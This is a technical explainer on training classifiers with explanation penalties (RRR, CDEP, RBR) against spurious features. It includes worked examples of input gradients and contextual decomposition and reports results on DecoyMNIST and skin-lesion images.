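# Influence functions and contextual decomposition as training penalties against spurious features

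## Training a classifier with a penalty on its explanations

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "pneumonia" to a chest X-ray or "positive" to a movie review. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels on a set of examples. The usual loss depends only on outputs and labels, so two classifiers with identical outputs get the same loss even if one relies on the lungs and the other on text printed in the corner of the X-ray.

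An explanation penalty is an extra loss term that can differ between two such classifiers. To compute it, the developer runs an explanation method on each training example. The method scores input features (pixels, words, columns in a table) for their part in the output, and the penalty grows when features that a person has marked as irrelevant receive weight. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) pioneered this for neural networks in *Right for the Right Reasons*, with a method called RRR. Their explanation was the input gradient, which is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature, with the model held fixed.

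Two later methods also use a penalty but apply it to different kinds of explanation. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which scores groups of features. *Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) introduced "right for better reasons" (RBR), which uses influence functions to estimate how a fitted model would change if its training data changed.

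### Spurious features and masks

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the classifier will be used. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) cites systems for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays that exploited hospital tags on the images and then generalised poorly. If one hospital contributes most of the pneumonia cases in a dataset, its tag predicts pneumonia, though it has no medical content, and the prediction fails at a new hospital. Testing on held-out images from the original hospitals will not reveal the problem, because those images carry the same tags.

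Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task as well as the data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the waterbirds mostly have water behind them. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by appearance, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's own features are spurious. The correlation between waterbirds and water exists in nature, while other correlations come from how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of one class.

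Ordinary training has no safeguard against either kind. The labels do not specify how to solve the task, so minimising the loss tends to favour a spurious feature that is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one. A person has to supply the missing information, and in this line of work they usually supply it as a mask.

A mask is a per-example annotation that marks which input features the classifier should not use. For an X-ray, it can be a grid the size of the image, with ones over the hospital tag and zeros everywhere else. Despite the name, the classifier receives the complete image, tag included, both in training and in use. Only the penalty calculation uses the mask, so it is not needed after training.

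Ross and colleagues left the marked features in place partly because people draw masks imprecisely. Deleting everything under a mask may delete useful pixels too, whereas a soft penalty only discourages the classifier from using them. A mask for each example also lets a feature count as irrelevant in one image and relevant in another, which a single list of forbidden features for the whole dataset would not allow. However, the classifier can still use the tag if the penalty is too weak or if the explanation method doesn't detect that it is doing so.

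### The general objective

Most methods in this family minimise some version of

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{class}}\big(f(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}\big(E(f, x),\, m\big)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an input, $y$ its label, $E$ the explanation method and $m$ the mask. Rieger and colleagues wrote the objective in this general form in 2020, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, still use it as the standard formulation.

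The penalty weight λ sets how much the explanation penalty counts relative to the classification loss. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. If λ is very large, the classification loss becomes negligible and, as Ross and colleagues found, the network does no better than random guessing. They recommended a value that makes the two terms roughly equal in size. λ has no universal scale because explanation methods produce scores in different units. On one set of photographs, Shao and colleagues set λ to 10 million for RBR and 1 for RRR, but this difference does not show which penalty was stricter.

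A designer can use the mask to lower the scores of irrelevant features or to raise those of relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose to lower the scores of irrelevant features, for which the target gradient is zero. The target for a relevant feature is harder to set. For many models, its gradient should be small when the input is far from the decision boundary (the surface in input space where the predicted label changes), and nobody knows in advance how large it should be elsewhere.

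### The RRR loss

Let $n$ run over the training examples, $d$ over the features and $k$ over the classes, and let $p_{nk}$ be the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$. Write $s_n = \sum_k \log p_{nk}$ for the summed log-probabilities of one example. The RRR loss is then

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n,d} m_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

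The first term is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, in which $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The second term is the explanation penalty, in which the mask entry $m_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ is irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 if not. For each irrelevant feature, the penalty adds up the log probabilities of all the classes, differentiates the sum with respect to that feature and squares the result. The last term, a small constant times the sum of the squared parameters $\theta$, is a common way to keep the parameters small.

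The penalty is zero wherever the mask is zero, so examples without annotations can stay in the training set and contribute only their labels. If the mask is one everywhere, the penalty shrinks all the input gradients, which is a general-purpose form of regularisation that Drucker and Le Cun studied in 1992. To steer the classifier away from a particular rule, the mask must select only some of the input features.

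A classifier with two features is enough to show the arithmetic. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from Ross and colleagues' paper. Let feature 1 be relevant and feature 2 spurious, with weights (1, 2) and no constant term. For the input (1, 1) with label 1:

- The weighted sum is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and the logistic function turns it into a predicted probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.953.
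- The cross-entropy is −ln 0.953, or about 0.049. As far as the labels go, there is little left to improve.
- The summed log-probability is ln p + ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to feature 2 is (1 − 2p) times the weight 2, which comes to −1.81.
- The squared penalty is 3.28. Feature 1 has a gradient of −0.905, but its mask entry is 0 and it adds nothing.

The penalty is about 67 times the classification loss, so a λ near 0.015 makes the two terms equal. At that value, the derivative with respect to the weight on feature 2 is −0.047 for the cross-entropy and +0.059 for the weighted penalty. The sum is positive, so a step of gradient descent lowers the weight, whereas the cross-entropy alone would raise it. If the weight reaches zero, the penalty is also zero, and the predicted probability drops to 0.731 with the other weights unchanged. Raising the weight on feature 1 to 3 would restore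 the probability to 0.953, with the prediction now based entirely on the relevant feature.

The example also suggests why the loss uses log-probabilities. The gradient of the probability itself with respect to feature 2 is only 0.09, or 0.008 when squared, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at 0.953. A penalty on this squared gradient would almost disappear on the examples where the classifier is most confident. Ross and colleagues report that penalising the log-probability worked best in practice, and that summing over classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone. With two classes, however, the summed penalty is zero when p is exactly 0.5, whatever the weight, because the factor 1 − 2p is zero.

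### DecoyMNIST

The best-known test of RRR is DecoyMNIST, which Ross and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They placed a 4 × 4 grey patch in a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training set, the patch's brightness is 255 − 25y for digit y, so a 0 has a white patch (255) and a 9 has a nearly black one (30). In the test set, the brightness is random. A classifier can therefore label every training image correctly from the patch alone, but that rule does no better than chance on the test images.

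The network had two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units. On plain MNIST it reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% at test. On DecoyMNIST its training accuracy rose to 99.6% and its test accuracy fell to 55%. Ross and colleagues then trained the same network with a mask over the patches and the gradient penalty, and test accuracy returned to its plain MNIST level.

Even the unpenalised network did far better than the 10% that guessing would give. Ross and colleagues thought the network learned some of both rules because the patch rule is not especially simple and the digits are not especially complex. Rieger and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a convolutional network (the usual type for images) and averaged thirty runs. Test accuracy was 60.1% without a penalty and 99.0% with RRR.

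DecoyMNIST is also an easy case. The patch always sits in a corner and never overlaps the digit, and the experimenters put it there themselves, so the mask covers it exactly. Success on DecoyMNIST shows that a gradient penalty can steer a network away from a spurious feature when that feature is a separate, known set of pixels. It is little evidence that the penalty would work when the spurious feature shares its pixels with the relevant one, as colour does with shape.

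### Complaints about the input gradient

Input gradients are still in use. Dembinsky and colleagues chose them as the training signal for their 2026 comparison, citing an earlier study in which plain gradients slightly outperformed the other signals tested. But RRR's critics have criticized the gradient on several grounds, and CDEP and RBR each address some of these criticisms.

One problem with the RRR penalty is computational. The penalty already contains a derivative, so lowering it by gradient descent requires differentiating that derivative again, with respect to the parameters. In the two-feature classifier this takes a line of calculus (the penalty of 3.28 has a derivative of 3.93 with respect to the weight on feature 2), but in a deep network the calculation runs back through every layer. Rieger and colleagues object that every component of the network must then be twice differentiable,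 and that even the simplest gradient-based method more than doubles the memory needed for a given batch of examples. CDEP avoids the second derivative because contextual decomposition computes its scores during the forward pass, the same layer-by-layer calculation that produces the prediction. Ordinary training software then only has to differentiate the scores once.

The gradient also scores features one at a time. If a mask covers a thousand pixels, the RRR penalty on it is the sum of a thousand separate squared slopes. When a model outputs the product of two features and both are 0, each slope is zero, because changing either feature alone leaves the product at 0. A penalty on both slopes is therefore also zero, even though changing both features to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1. This joint effect is called a feature interaction. Rieger and colleagues had cases like digit shape in mind,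 where the shape depends on a group of pixels rather than any single one. CDEP addresses this limitation directly, because contextual decomposition takes a whole group of features and splits the network's output into a part credited to the group and a remainder.

Shao and colleagues raised a different objection: an input gradient describes how the output would change if someone altered the input and left the model alone, but not how the model came to be that way. In the two-feature example, the gradient of −1.81 reflects the weight of 2 on the spurious feature, but not which training examples produced that weight or how it would change if those examples were different. RBR tries to address this by multiplying the input gradient by a simplified influence function, so a marked feature incurs a large penalty when it affects the output and changing it would also shift the fitted parameters. RBR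 does not address the computational objection, because the influence term is itself a second derivative, taken once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the input, and training has to differentiate it again.

The most basic complaint is that a gradient is a local slope, so it can be zero at one point even if the function rises steeply a short distance away. Ross and colleagues themselves acknowledged a version of this, noting that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary and so miss features that matter. Heo and colleagues demonstrated the problem in training by fitting a small network to two-dimensional data in which the vertical coordinate was irrelevant, and penalising the gradient along that coordinate. The resulting decision boundary was close to vertical at the training points, as the penalty required, but it curved overall, so the predicted class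 still depended on the vertical coordinate. The boundary straightened only when they added a strong penalty on the size of the parameters, which smooths the whole function.

Heo and colleagues also proved a result for Gaussian process regression, which infers a function from data under an explicit assumption about how smooth the function is. Even if the output's slope with respect to the irrelevant feature is fixed at zero at every training point, the output still changes when that feature changes, and the minimum change in output grows with the size of the change in the feature. This minimum is small only if the function is assumed to be very smooth, which may reduce accuracy. The proof does not cover neural networks, for which the evidence here comes from a toy dataset. Heo and colleagues think the result may extend to other local explanation methods.

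CDEP partly answers this complaint, because a contextual decomposition score is a share of the output and can be large where the slope is flat. RBR's penalty still has the input gradient as a factor, so it is zero wherever that gradient is exactly zero. Like RRR, both methods compute their scores at the training examples, and neither directly constrains how the classifier behaves between those examples.

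## How contextual decomposition scores a group of features

Contextual decomposition (CD) splits a network's output into β, the score of the chosen group of features, and γ, the remainder, which includes the effects of the other features and most of the group's interactions with them. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced the method for LSTMs, a type of network that reads text one word at a time. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) adapted it to image classifiers and other common networks, using simpler rules.

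### The rules for each layer

CD splits a logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. A network computes its logits by passing the input through a series of layers, and CD passes a pair of inputs, β and γ, through the same layers. At the start, β contains the values of the features in the group and γ contains the values of the other features, with zeros in the remaining positions of each. Each layer turns the pair into a new pair whose sum is the layer's true output, so the final pair adds up to the logit.

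A fully connected or convolutional layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$, called the bias. The multiplication is easy to split, because $W(\beta+\gamma) = W\beta + W\gamma$. The bias comes from neither part, so Singh and colleagues share it out in proportion to the absolute size of the two products. If $s$ is the group's share of the bias, the new pair is

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = W\beta + s\,b \qquad\quad \gamma_{\text{new}} = W\gamma + (1-s)\,b \qquad\quad \text{with } s = \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta|+|W\gamma|}$$

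The calculation is separate for each unit in the layer. If a unit receives 3 from the group and −1 from the rest, and its bias is 0.8, the group gets three quarters of the bias. β becomes 3.6, γ becomes −0.8, and their sum is 2.8, as in the ordinary network.

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. CD applies it to β by itself and assigns whatever is left of the true output to γ:

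$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta) \qquad\quad \gamma_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \beta_{\text{new}}$$

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. CD finds the position of that value in the ordinary forward pass and takes β and γ from there, even if β alone is larger elsewhere. For dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, CD applies the same operation to β and γ separately. Scoring one group takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

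The group can be a single feature, a patch of pixels or the entire input. The interaction between two features can therefore be measured as the score of the pair minus the sum of their individual scores.

CD can also score groups of transformed features, such as the frequencies that make up an image, rather than raw pixels or words. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) do this in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* by putting the inverse transform in front of the network and running CD on the combination.

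### A worked example

Consider a network that computes f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). It has two hidden units and no biases, and its output is the distance between the two features. At (3, 1) the output is 2. The rules give the following scores:

- For the group {x₁}, the first unit receives β = 3 and γ = −1, and the second receives β = −3 and γ = 1. After the ReLU, β is 3 in the first unit and 0 in the second. The group's score is 3 and the remainder is −1.
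- For {x₂}, the first unit receives β = −1 and γ = 3, and the second receives β = 1 and γ = −3. After the ReLU, β is 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. The score is 1 and the remainder is 1.
- For {x₁, x₂}, the whole input is in β, so the score is 2 and the remainder is 0.

The interaction is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2. Each feature would produce a positive output by itself, but together they partly cancel.

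The input gradient and the CD score for x₂ have opposite signs. Near (3, 1), only the first unit is active, so the function is locally x₁ − x₂ and the gradient with respect to x₂ is −1. The CD score for x₂ is +1, because the network would output 1 if x₂ were the only feature present. They differ because the gradient measures the effect of a small change to x₂ while x₁ stays at 3, whereas the CD score measures the output that x₂ = 1 produces without x₁. A positive CD score therefore does not imply that raising x₂ would raise the output.

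Deleting features is a third option. The usual method, occlusion, sets a group to zero and records how far the output falls. Deleting x₂ raises the output from 2 to 3, so its score is −1, and deleting x₁ lowers the output to 1, so its score is +1. Deletion removes a feature from the complete input, while CD, in this network, adds the feature to an empty one. As a result, the two methods disagree about the sign of the interaction:

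| Method | {x₁} | {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Deletion | 1 | −1 | 2 | +2 |
| Average of CD and deletion | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Input gradient | 1 | −1 | no group score | none |

In any network with only weights and ReLUs, a group's CD score exactly equals the network's output when every other feature is set to zero. Biases and max-pooling break this equivalence, because CD then uses the complete input to divide up the bias and to choose which position max-pooling selects. Singh and colleagues compared CD with deletion and with running the group alone in VGG-16, a large image classifier. In the early layers, CD's activations looked similar to those from the other two methods, but they diverged in later layers.

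Like deletion, though, CD gives zero a special status. If every feature in a group is zero, β starts at zero, receives no share of any bias and stays at zero through every layer. The score is then zero however strongly the network would react to a change in those features. At (3, 0), for example, the CD score for x₂ is 0 while its gradient is still −1. A developer who penalises CD scores therefore needs to know what zero means in the data. It may be black in one image dataset and average grey in another, depending on how the pixels were rescaled.

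### What is conventional in the rules

β and γ always add up to the correct output, but many other splits would do so too. The rules for the bias and the ReLU are choices, and the scores depend on them.

CD's rule for dividing the bias can determine whether it finds an interaction between features. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and both features are 1, so the output is 1. Neither feature alone would activate the unit, so the two act jointly. When CD scores the features separately, it gives each half of the bias, so each gets 0.5. The pair gets 1, the sum of the separate scores, so the interaction is zero. If the group always received the entire bias, the separate scores would be 0 and the interaction would be 1.

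In the same unit, a group's score can also change when the group itself doesn't. If x₂ rises to 3, x₁ gets only a quarter of the negative bias, and its score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) criticise CD on this ground in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. They argue that measuring what two phrases contribute jointly requires first scoring each phrase independently of its context, which neither version of CD does. Context affects the score through the activation functions in the 2018 LSTM version and through the bias in the later version.

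It is also unclear whether a group should get any credit for a bias term. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) generalised the LSTM rules from *Beyond Word Importance* and found evidence that a language model had default categories, singular and masculine, built into its weights. Number and gender information in the words mattered mainly for plural and feminine phrases. If a bias term encodes such a default, giving a phrase a share of it credits the phrase with something the network would have supplied anyway.

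The ReLU rule applies the ReLU to β first and assigns the rest of the activation to γ. Reversing the order reproduces the deletion scores in the worked example. Averaging the two orders gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 0. There is no interaction because the averaged shares always add up to the activation.

For a penalty, the choice of order matters most when a feature only suppresses a unit. In the first half of the worked example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), again at (3, 1), the output is 2, and it would be 3 without x₂. But the CD score for x₂ is ReLU(−1) = 0, because x₂ has nothing to suppress when it is alone. If x₂ is the spurious feature, a penalty that pushes its score towards zero has no effect here, whereas a gradient penalty would have one because the slope with respect to x₂ is −1.

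Singh and colleagues chose their rules empirically rather than deriving them from a principle. They first extended the 2018 rules, which average over orders, but the result performed poorly on deep image networks. Splitting the bias made the heat maps less noisy, and the new ReLU rule stopped scores from becoming implausibly large in regions that should not have mattered. They judged both improvements by looking at example images. On their smaller text and digit models, the changes made little difference.

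### The original version for LSTMs

An LSTM carries two vectors from word to word, a cell state $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$. At each word it updates them with

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \qquad\quad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry and $g_t$ is the proposed new content. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ have entries between 0 and 1, and they control how much old content to keep, how much new content to add and how much to pass on. Each gate, like $g_t$, depends on both the current word and the previous hidden state.

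Murdoch and colleagues see these products as the place where words interact. They write each gate as a sum of contributions from the current word, the phrase so far, the words outside the phrase and the bias. Multiplying two such sums produces cross-terms. A term goes to β if it involves only the phrase, or the phrase and one bias. It goes to γ if it involves any word outside the phrase or is the product of two biases.

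Suppose the input is "not bad" and the phrase being scored is "bad". A term that multiplies a contribution from "not" by one from "bad" goes to γ. If the phrase being scored is "not bad", the same term goes to β, so it counts toward the phrase's score, though it is in neither word's score. The phrase's score is the output weights multiplied by the value of β at the end of the text.

To write a gate as a sum, the method has to split a curved function. For two inputs, the share of $y_1$ in $\tanh(y_1+y_2)$ is

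$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1)-\tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\big]$$

This is the average of what $y_1$ adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. With up to four inputs, the method averages over all the orders. If one input is a bias, Murdoch and colleagues considered only orders that start with it, because this improved their results. They also did not decompose the output gate $o_t$, since doing so brought no improvement. This gate depends on all the words so far, so words outside the phrase can still change the size of β.

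*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) uses CD to measure how strongly words depend on one another. It treats the decomposition as an approximation because words combine nonlinearly, so no split can give the exact effect of a phrase. Dividing credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words adds further error.

### Evidence on faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network computes. Murdoch and colleagues tested CD's faithfulness indirectly, on LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. They compared CD's scores for single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simple model that assigns each word a fixed weight. On movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the correlation was 0.76 for CD, 0.72 for integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference input) and at most 0.51 for the other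 methods. On Yelp reviews, CD's correlation was 0.52, slightly below the 0.56 of an earlier decomposition method.

Murdoch and colleagues also looked for reviews in which a long phrase has the opposite sentiment to the whole review. A good method should score the positive phrases higher than the negative ones. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), CD reached 0.74, compared with 0.61 for gradients and 0.58 for deleting words. In a third test, on negation, they subtracted the separate scores of the negation word and the negated phrase from the score of the full phrase. The resulting interactions clearly distinguished cases like "isn't a bad film" from cases like "isn't very interesting".

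Arras, Osman and colleagues object to this type of evidence in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019). A logistic regression ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use, so a faithful explanation of the LSTM might well disagree with the regression. They say phrase labels have a similar problem because annotators assign them without regard to the rest of the sentence. The objection seems right, so these results show that CD scores make sense given the text, but not that they accurately describe the network.

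Singh and colleagues mostly tested a procedure built on CD that starts with single features and repeatedly merges those with high interaction scores into larger groups. Eleven graduate students saw explanations of two networks, one with some of its weights scrambled, and had to pick the more accurate network. On movie reviews, only plain CD and the merging procedure helped them do better than chance. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, only the merging procedure did, and its lead over the other methods was not statistically significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). Explanation penalties use plain CD, for which these results provide little support on images.

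The same paper includes an example more relevant to training penalties. VGG-16 correctly labelled a photograph as "puck", and the CD scores showed that the network relied on the hockey player's skates as well as the puck. Skates are a useful clue in ImageNet but could mislead the classifier elsewhere. But one photograph doesn't show how reliably CD finds such features.

Arras and colleagues tested the LSTM version more directly by training 50 single-unit LSTMs on each of two tasks with a known answer. Each input was a sequence of numbers, each placed in one of two channels. Only two numbers were in the first channel, and the network had to add them or subtract the second from the first. A faithful score for each of these two numbers should track its value, with the sign reversed for the subtracted number. On addition, CD's scores correlated almost perfectly with both numbers. On subtraction,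 the correlations should have been close to +1 and −1, but they averaged −0.26 and −0.50, with large variation between networks. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave correlations of 0.98 and −0.99. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates were near the flat ends of their curves, where splitting them into a sum becomes inaccurate.

CD did much better in their experiment on real sentences. They removed up to three words per sentence, starting with those each method scored highest, and measured how much a sentiment classifier's accuracy changed. On a scale where random removal is 0 and removal guided by deletion scores is 100, CD reached 92, gradient times input 66 and the squared gradient 35. So CD was good at finding the words that mattered to this classifier, even though it failed on a tiny network in which order was essential. Both experiments used the 2018 rules, and the subtraction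 failure may not carry over to image networks, which have no gates.

### Versions for transformers

Most current language models are transformers, and neither original set of rules covers attention, the central component of a transformer. An attention head updates the vector at each position in a text by taking a weighted average of vectors from other positions. It computes the weights by multiplying "query" and "key" vectors and applying a softmax, which turns the products into positive numbers that add up to 1.

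Jin and colleagues applied a modified CD to BERT, an early transformer, by leaving the softmax undecomposed. Their version also averages the activation rule over many sampled contexts instead of using a single one, so that a phrase's score depends less on the words around it. The same paper introduced sampling and occlusion, which deletes the phrase in sampled contexts and needs no layer rules.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, did decompose the softmax. Their rules, called CD-T, follow the same pattern as the ReLU rule:

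1. Split the queries, keys and values (the vectors to be averaged) with the linear rule, including its division of the bias.
2. Multiply the β parts of the query and key to get the group's part of the attention score. Every other product goes to γ.
3. Apply the softmax to the group's part alone to get the β weights, and subtract these from the true weights to get the γ weights.
4. Multiply the β weights by the β values. The rest of the head's output goes to γ.

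The third step adds another convention, under which a group that contributes nothing to the attention scores still gets uniform β weights. Its part of the scores is all zeros, and the softmax of zeros gives equal weight to every available position.

Hsu and colleagues used CD-T to find circuits, small sets of internal components responsible for a particular behaviour. Here β starts as the output of one attention head, measured as a deviation from its average, rather than as a group of input words. The method then tracks how much of that deviation reaches the model's answer or a later head. They tried it on three tasks that other researchers had analysed by hand, two with GPT-2 small and one with a four-layer model. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

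CD-T took seconds where an established method, ACDC, often took hours. Its rankings of heads agreed closely with the hand-made circuits, averaging 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It also needed fewer heads than a fast gradient-based method to match the full model's performance, but the hand-made circuits still did better at equal size. The experimenters checked the circuits by disabling all the other heads, so these results are evidence that CD scores can track causes inside a transformer. The experiments did not test scores for groups of input words, which an explanation penalty would need.

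Hsu and colleagues applied CD-T only to trained models, as Jin and colleagues did with their version. Rieger and colleagues penalised CD scores during training, but in convolutional networks and LSTMs. Computation and memory would not be obvious obstacles to penalising CD-T scores during training, because one decomposition takes about as much computation as a forward pass and less than three times the memory.

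Numerical instability could be a bigger problem, because over many layers β and γ can grow large with opposite signs while their sum stays small. Hsu and colleagues prevent this by setting one of the two to zero wherever their signs differ and giving the other the whole sum. In the earlier example, β and γ have opposite signs in both hidden units. If the larger part keeps the sum, this adjustment changes the score for x₁ from 3 to 2 and the score for x₂ from 1 to 0, and the interaction disappears. A penalty on the adjusted score of x₂ would then be zero, although the output still depends on x₂.

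## Penalising contextual decomposition scores in image and tabular classifiers

CDEP has the same structure as RRR, with a CD score in place of the input gradient. For each training example, the developer chooses one or more groups of features and sets a target score for each group. Rieger and colleagues then minimise

$$L = -\sum_{i,c} y_{ic}\log f(x_i)_c \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{S} \big\lVert \beta(x_i, S) - t_{i,S} \big\rVert_1$$

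where $i$ runs over the training examples, $c$ over the classes and $S$ over the chosen groups, and $t_{i,S}$ is the target. The first sum is the cross-entropy. The score β has one value per class, and the penalty adds up the absolute differences between these values and their targets.

RRR squares its gradients, so it pushes them toward zero less strongly as they shrink. CDEP penalises the absolute value of a score, so it pushes a score of 0.1 toward zero as strongly as a score of 2. CDEP also scores a marked region as one group, however many pixels it contains, so positive and negative contributions inside the region can cancel before the penalty applies.

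Rieger and colleagues set the target contextual decomposition score to zero for regions or words that should not matter. For properties that single pixels can carry, such as colour, they set a target of zero for individual pixels and did not penalise groups of pixels. In one experiment, they instead raised the importance of a chosen feature.

A person can write these targets for each example, but this is expensive, so Rieger and colleagues mostly used rules that a program can apply to the whole dataset. They warn that wrong or biased targets will produce a wrong or biased model, just as wrong labels would. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 10,000 and kept λ fixed during each training run, though they thought tying it to the size of the classification loss might make training more stable.

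The paper presents CDEP as suitable for any network architecture, but in practice every type of layer needs a CD rule. The instructions for its released code, *deep explanation penalization*, warn that the CD implementation does not work for all networks and that users may have to write their own function to go through the layers.

### What "zero importance" means

In the loss above, the penalty for an irrelevant group is zero when β is zero for every class. Rieger and colleagues also describe applying a softmax to the CD scores to turn them into probabilities, which are easier to compare with the targets. The softmax does not appear in their printed loss, and it changes what a target of zero means.

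They define the CD output as the pair (β, γ). Read literally, then, the softmax compares the group's score with the remainder, separately for each class:

$$s_c = \frac{e^{\beta_c}}{e^{\beta_c} + e^{\gamma_c}}$$

This share is one half when β and γ are equal, and it approaches zero only when β is far below γ. A softmax of β across the classes would fit the targets less well, because its values always add up to 1 and so cannot all be zero. In a ten-class problem, a group with no effect would get 0.1 for each class.

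Whether a network is penalised can depend on whether the penalty applies to β directly or to its share. The table shows three invented networks that classify an image as benign or malignant, with a target of zero for one patch in the image. Each network gives the benign class a probability of 0.88.

| Case | β (benign, malignant) | γ (benign, malignant) | Penalty on β | Penalty on the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
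| The patch decides everything | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| The same, with 5 added to both remainders | 1, −1 | 5, 5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| The patch has no effect | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0 | 1.00 |

A penalty on β distinguishes the networks that use the patch from the one that does not. A penalty on the share has the same value when the patch decides everything and when it has no effect. The share penalty also falls almost to zero when both remainders rise by 5, although this changes neither the prediction nor the patch's effect on it. A network could therefore lower the share penalty without relying less on the patch.

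Penalising the share also reduces reliance on an already dominant feature slowly, because the share's slope with respect to β is $s_c(1-s_c)$. This slope is 0.25 when β and γ are equal but only about 0.0003 when β exceeds γ by 8. The slow correction matters less if the penalty is active from the start of training, before the network has learned to rely on the feature.

This does not show that trained networks exploit the gap, and Rieger and colleagues' test results have to be judged separately. A developer who reuses CDEP should still check which quantity the code penalises. A λ chosen for one version may not suit the other, because β has no upper limit while the share cannot exceed 1.

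### Marked image regions

On DecoyMNIST, where the digit images have a grey patch in one corner, CDEP offers no advantage over older methods. In Rieger and colleagues' comparison, CDEP averaged 97.2% test accuracy, compared with 99.0% for RRR and 97.8% for expected gradients, which averages gradients along paths from many reference images. A separate patch is easy to penalise pixel by pixel, so scoring its pixels as a group adds little.

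Skin-lesion photographs are a more realistic test. Rieger and colleagues took 21,654 images with a definite diagnosis from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), 19,372 of benign lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones. About half of the benign images also contain a brightly coloured patch, which the paper compares to a band-aid, and none of the malignant images do. Every lesion pictured with a patch in this dataset is therefore benign. A classifier that learned this rule could label a cancer benign in a clinic because there was a patch beside it.

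Rieger and colleagues generated the masks automatically. They first ran SLIC, a standard algorithm that divides an image into segments of similar colour. A patch usually formed its own segment. They then computed each segment's average colour and kept the segments that differed strongly from what they describe as typical Caucasian skin. They repeated this filtering with different colour measures because some patches stood out by their hue and others by their saturation.

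This procedure makes thousands of masks with little effort, but the masks are only as accurate as the colour rule. The rule could miss a patch close to the assumed skin tone, and it could mistake darker skin for a patch. Rieger and colleagues noticed that the trained network gave less weight to patches whose colour was far from the assumed skin tone. They suggest that the network can identify these patches more easily. The masks may also have been more complete for these patches, since the rule selects segments by the same colour difference.

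Rieger and colleagues used a VGG-16 classifier pretrained on ImageNet, froze its convolutional layers and trained only the fully connected layers. They weighted the two classes equally in the loss because benign images outnumber malignant ones by more than eight to one.

Freezing layers reduces the computation CDEP needs during training. The frozen layers always produce the same β and γ for a given image and mask, so a program can compute these once and store them. *Re-CDEP*, a reimplementation that grew out of a 2021 reproducibility challenge, does this in a separate step before training. Only the last layers then need decomposing during training. RRR, by contrast, has to differentiate the output through the frozen layers back to the pixels.

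Freezing also means that the penalty can only change how the last layers use the convolutional features. The convolutional layers still detect patches, so success in this experiment would mean that the last layers learned to ignore this information.

Rieger and colleagues tested each network on all the test images and on the test images without patches. The results are averages over three runs:

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
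|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| No penalty, patched images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen benign one. F1 combines the share of cancers the network finds with the share of its cancer diagnoses that are correct. Both range from 0 to 1, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

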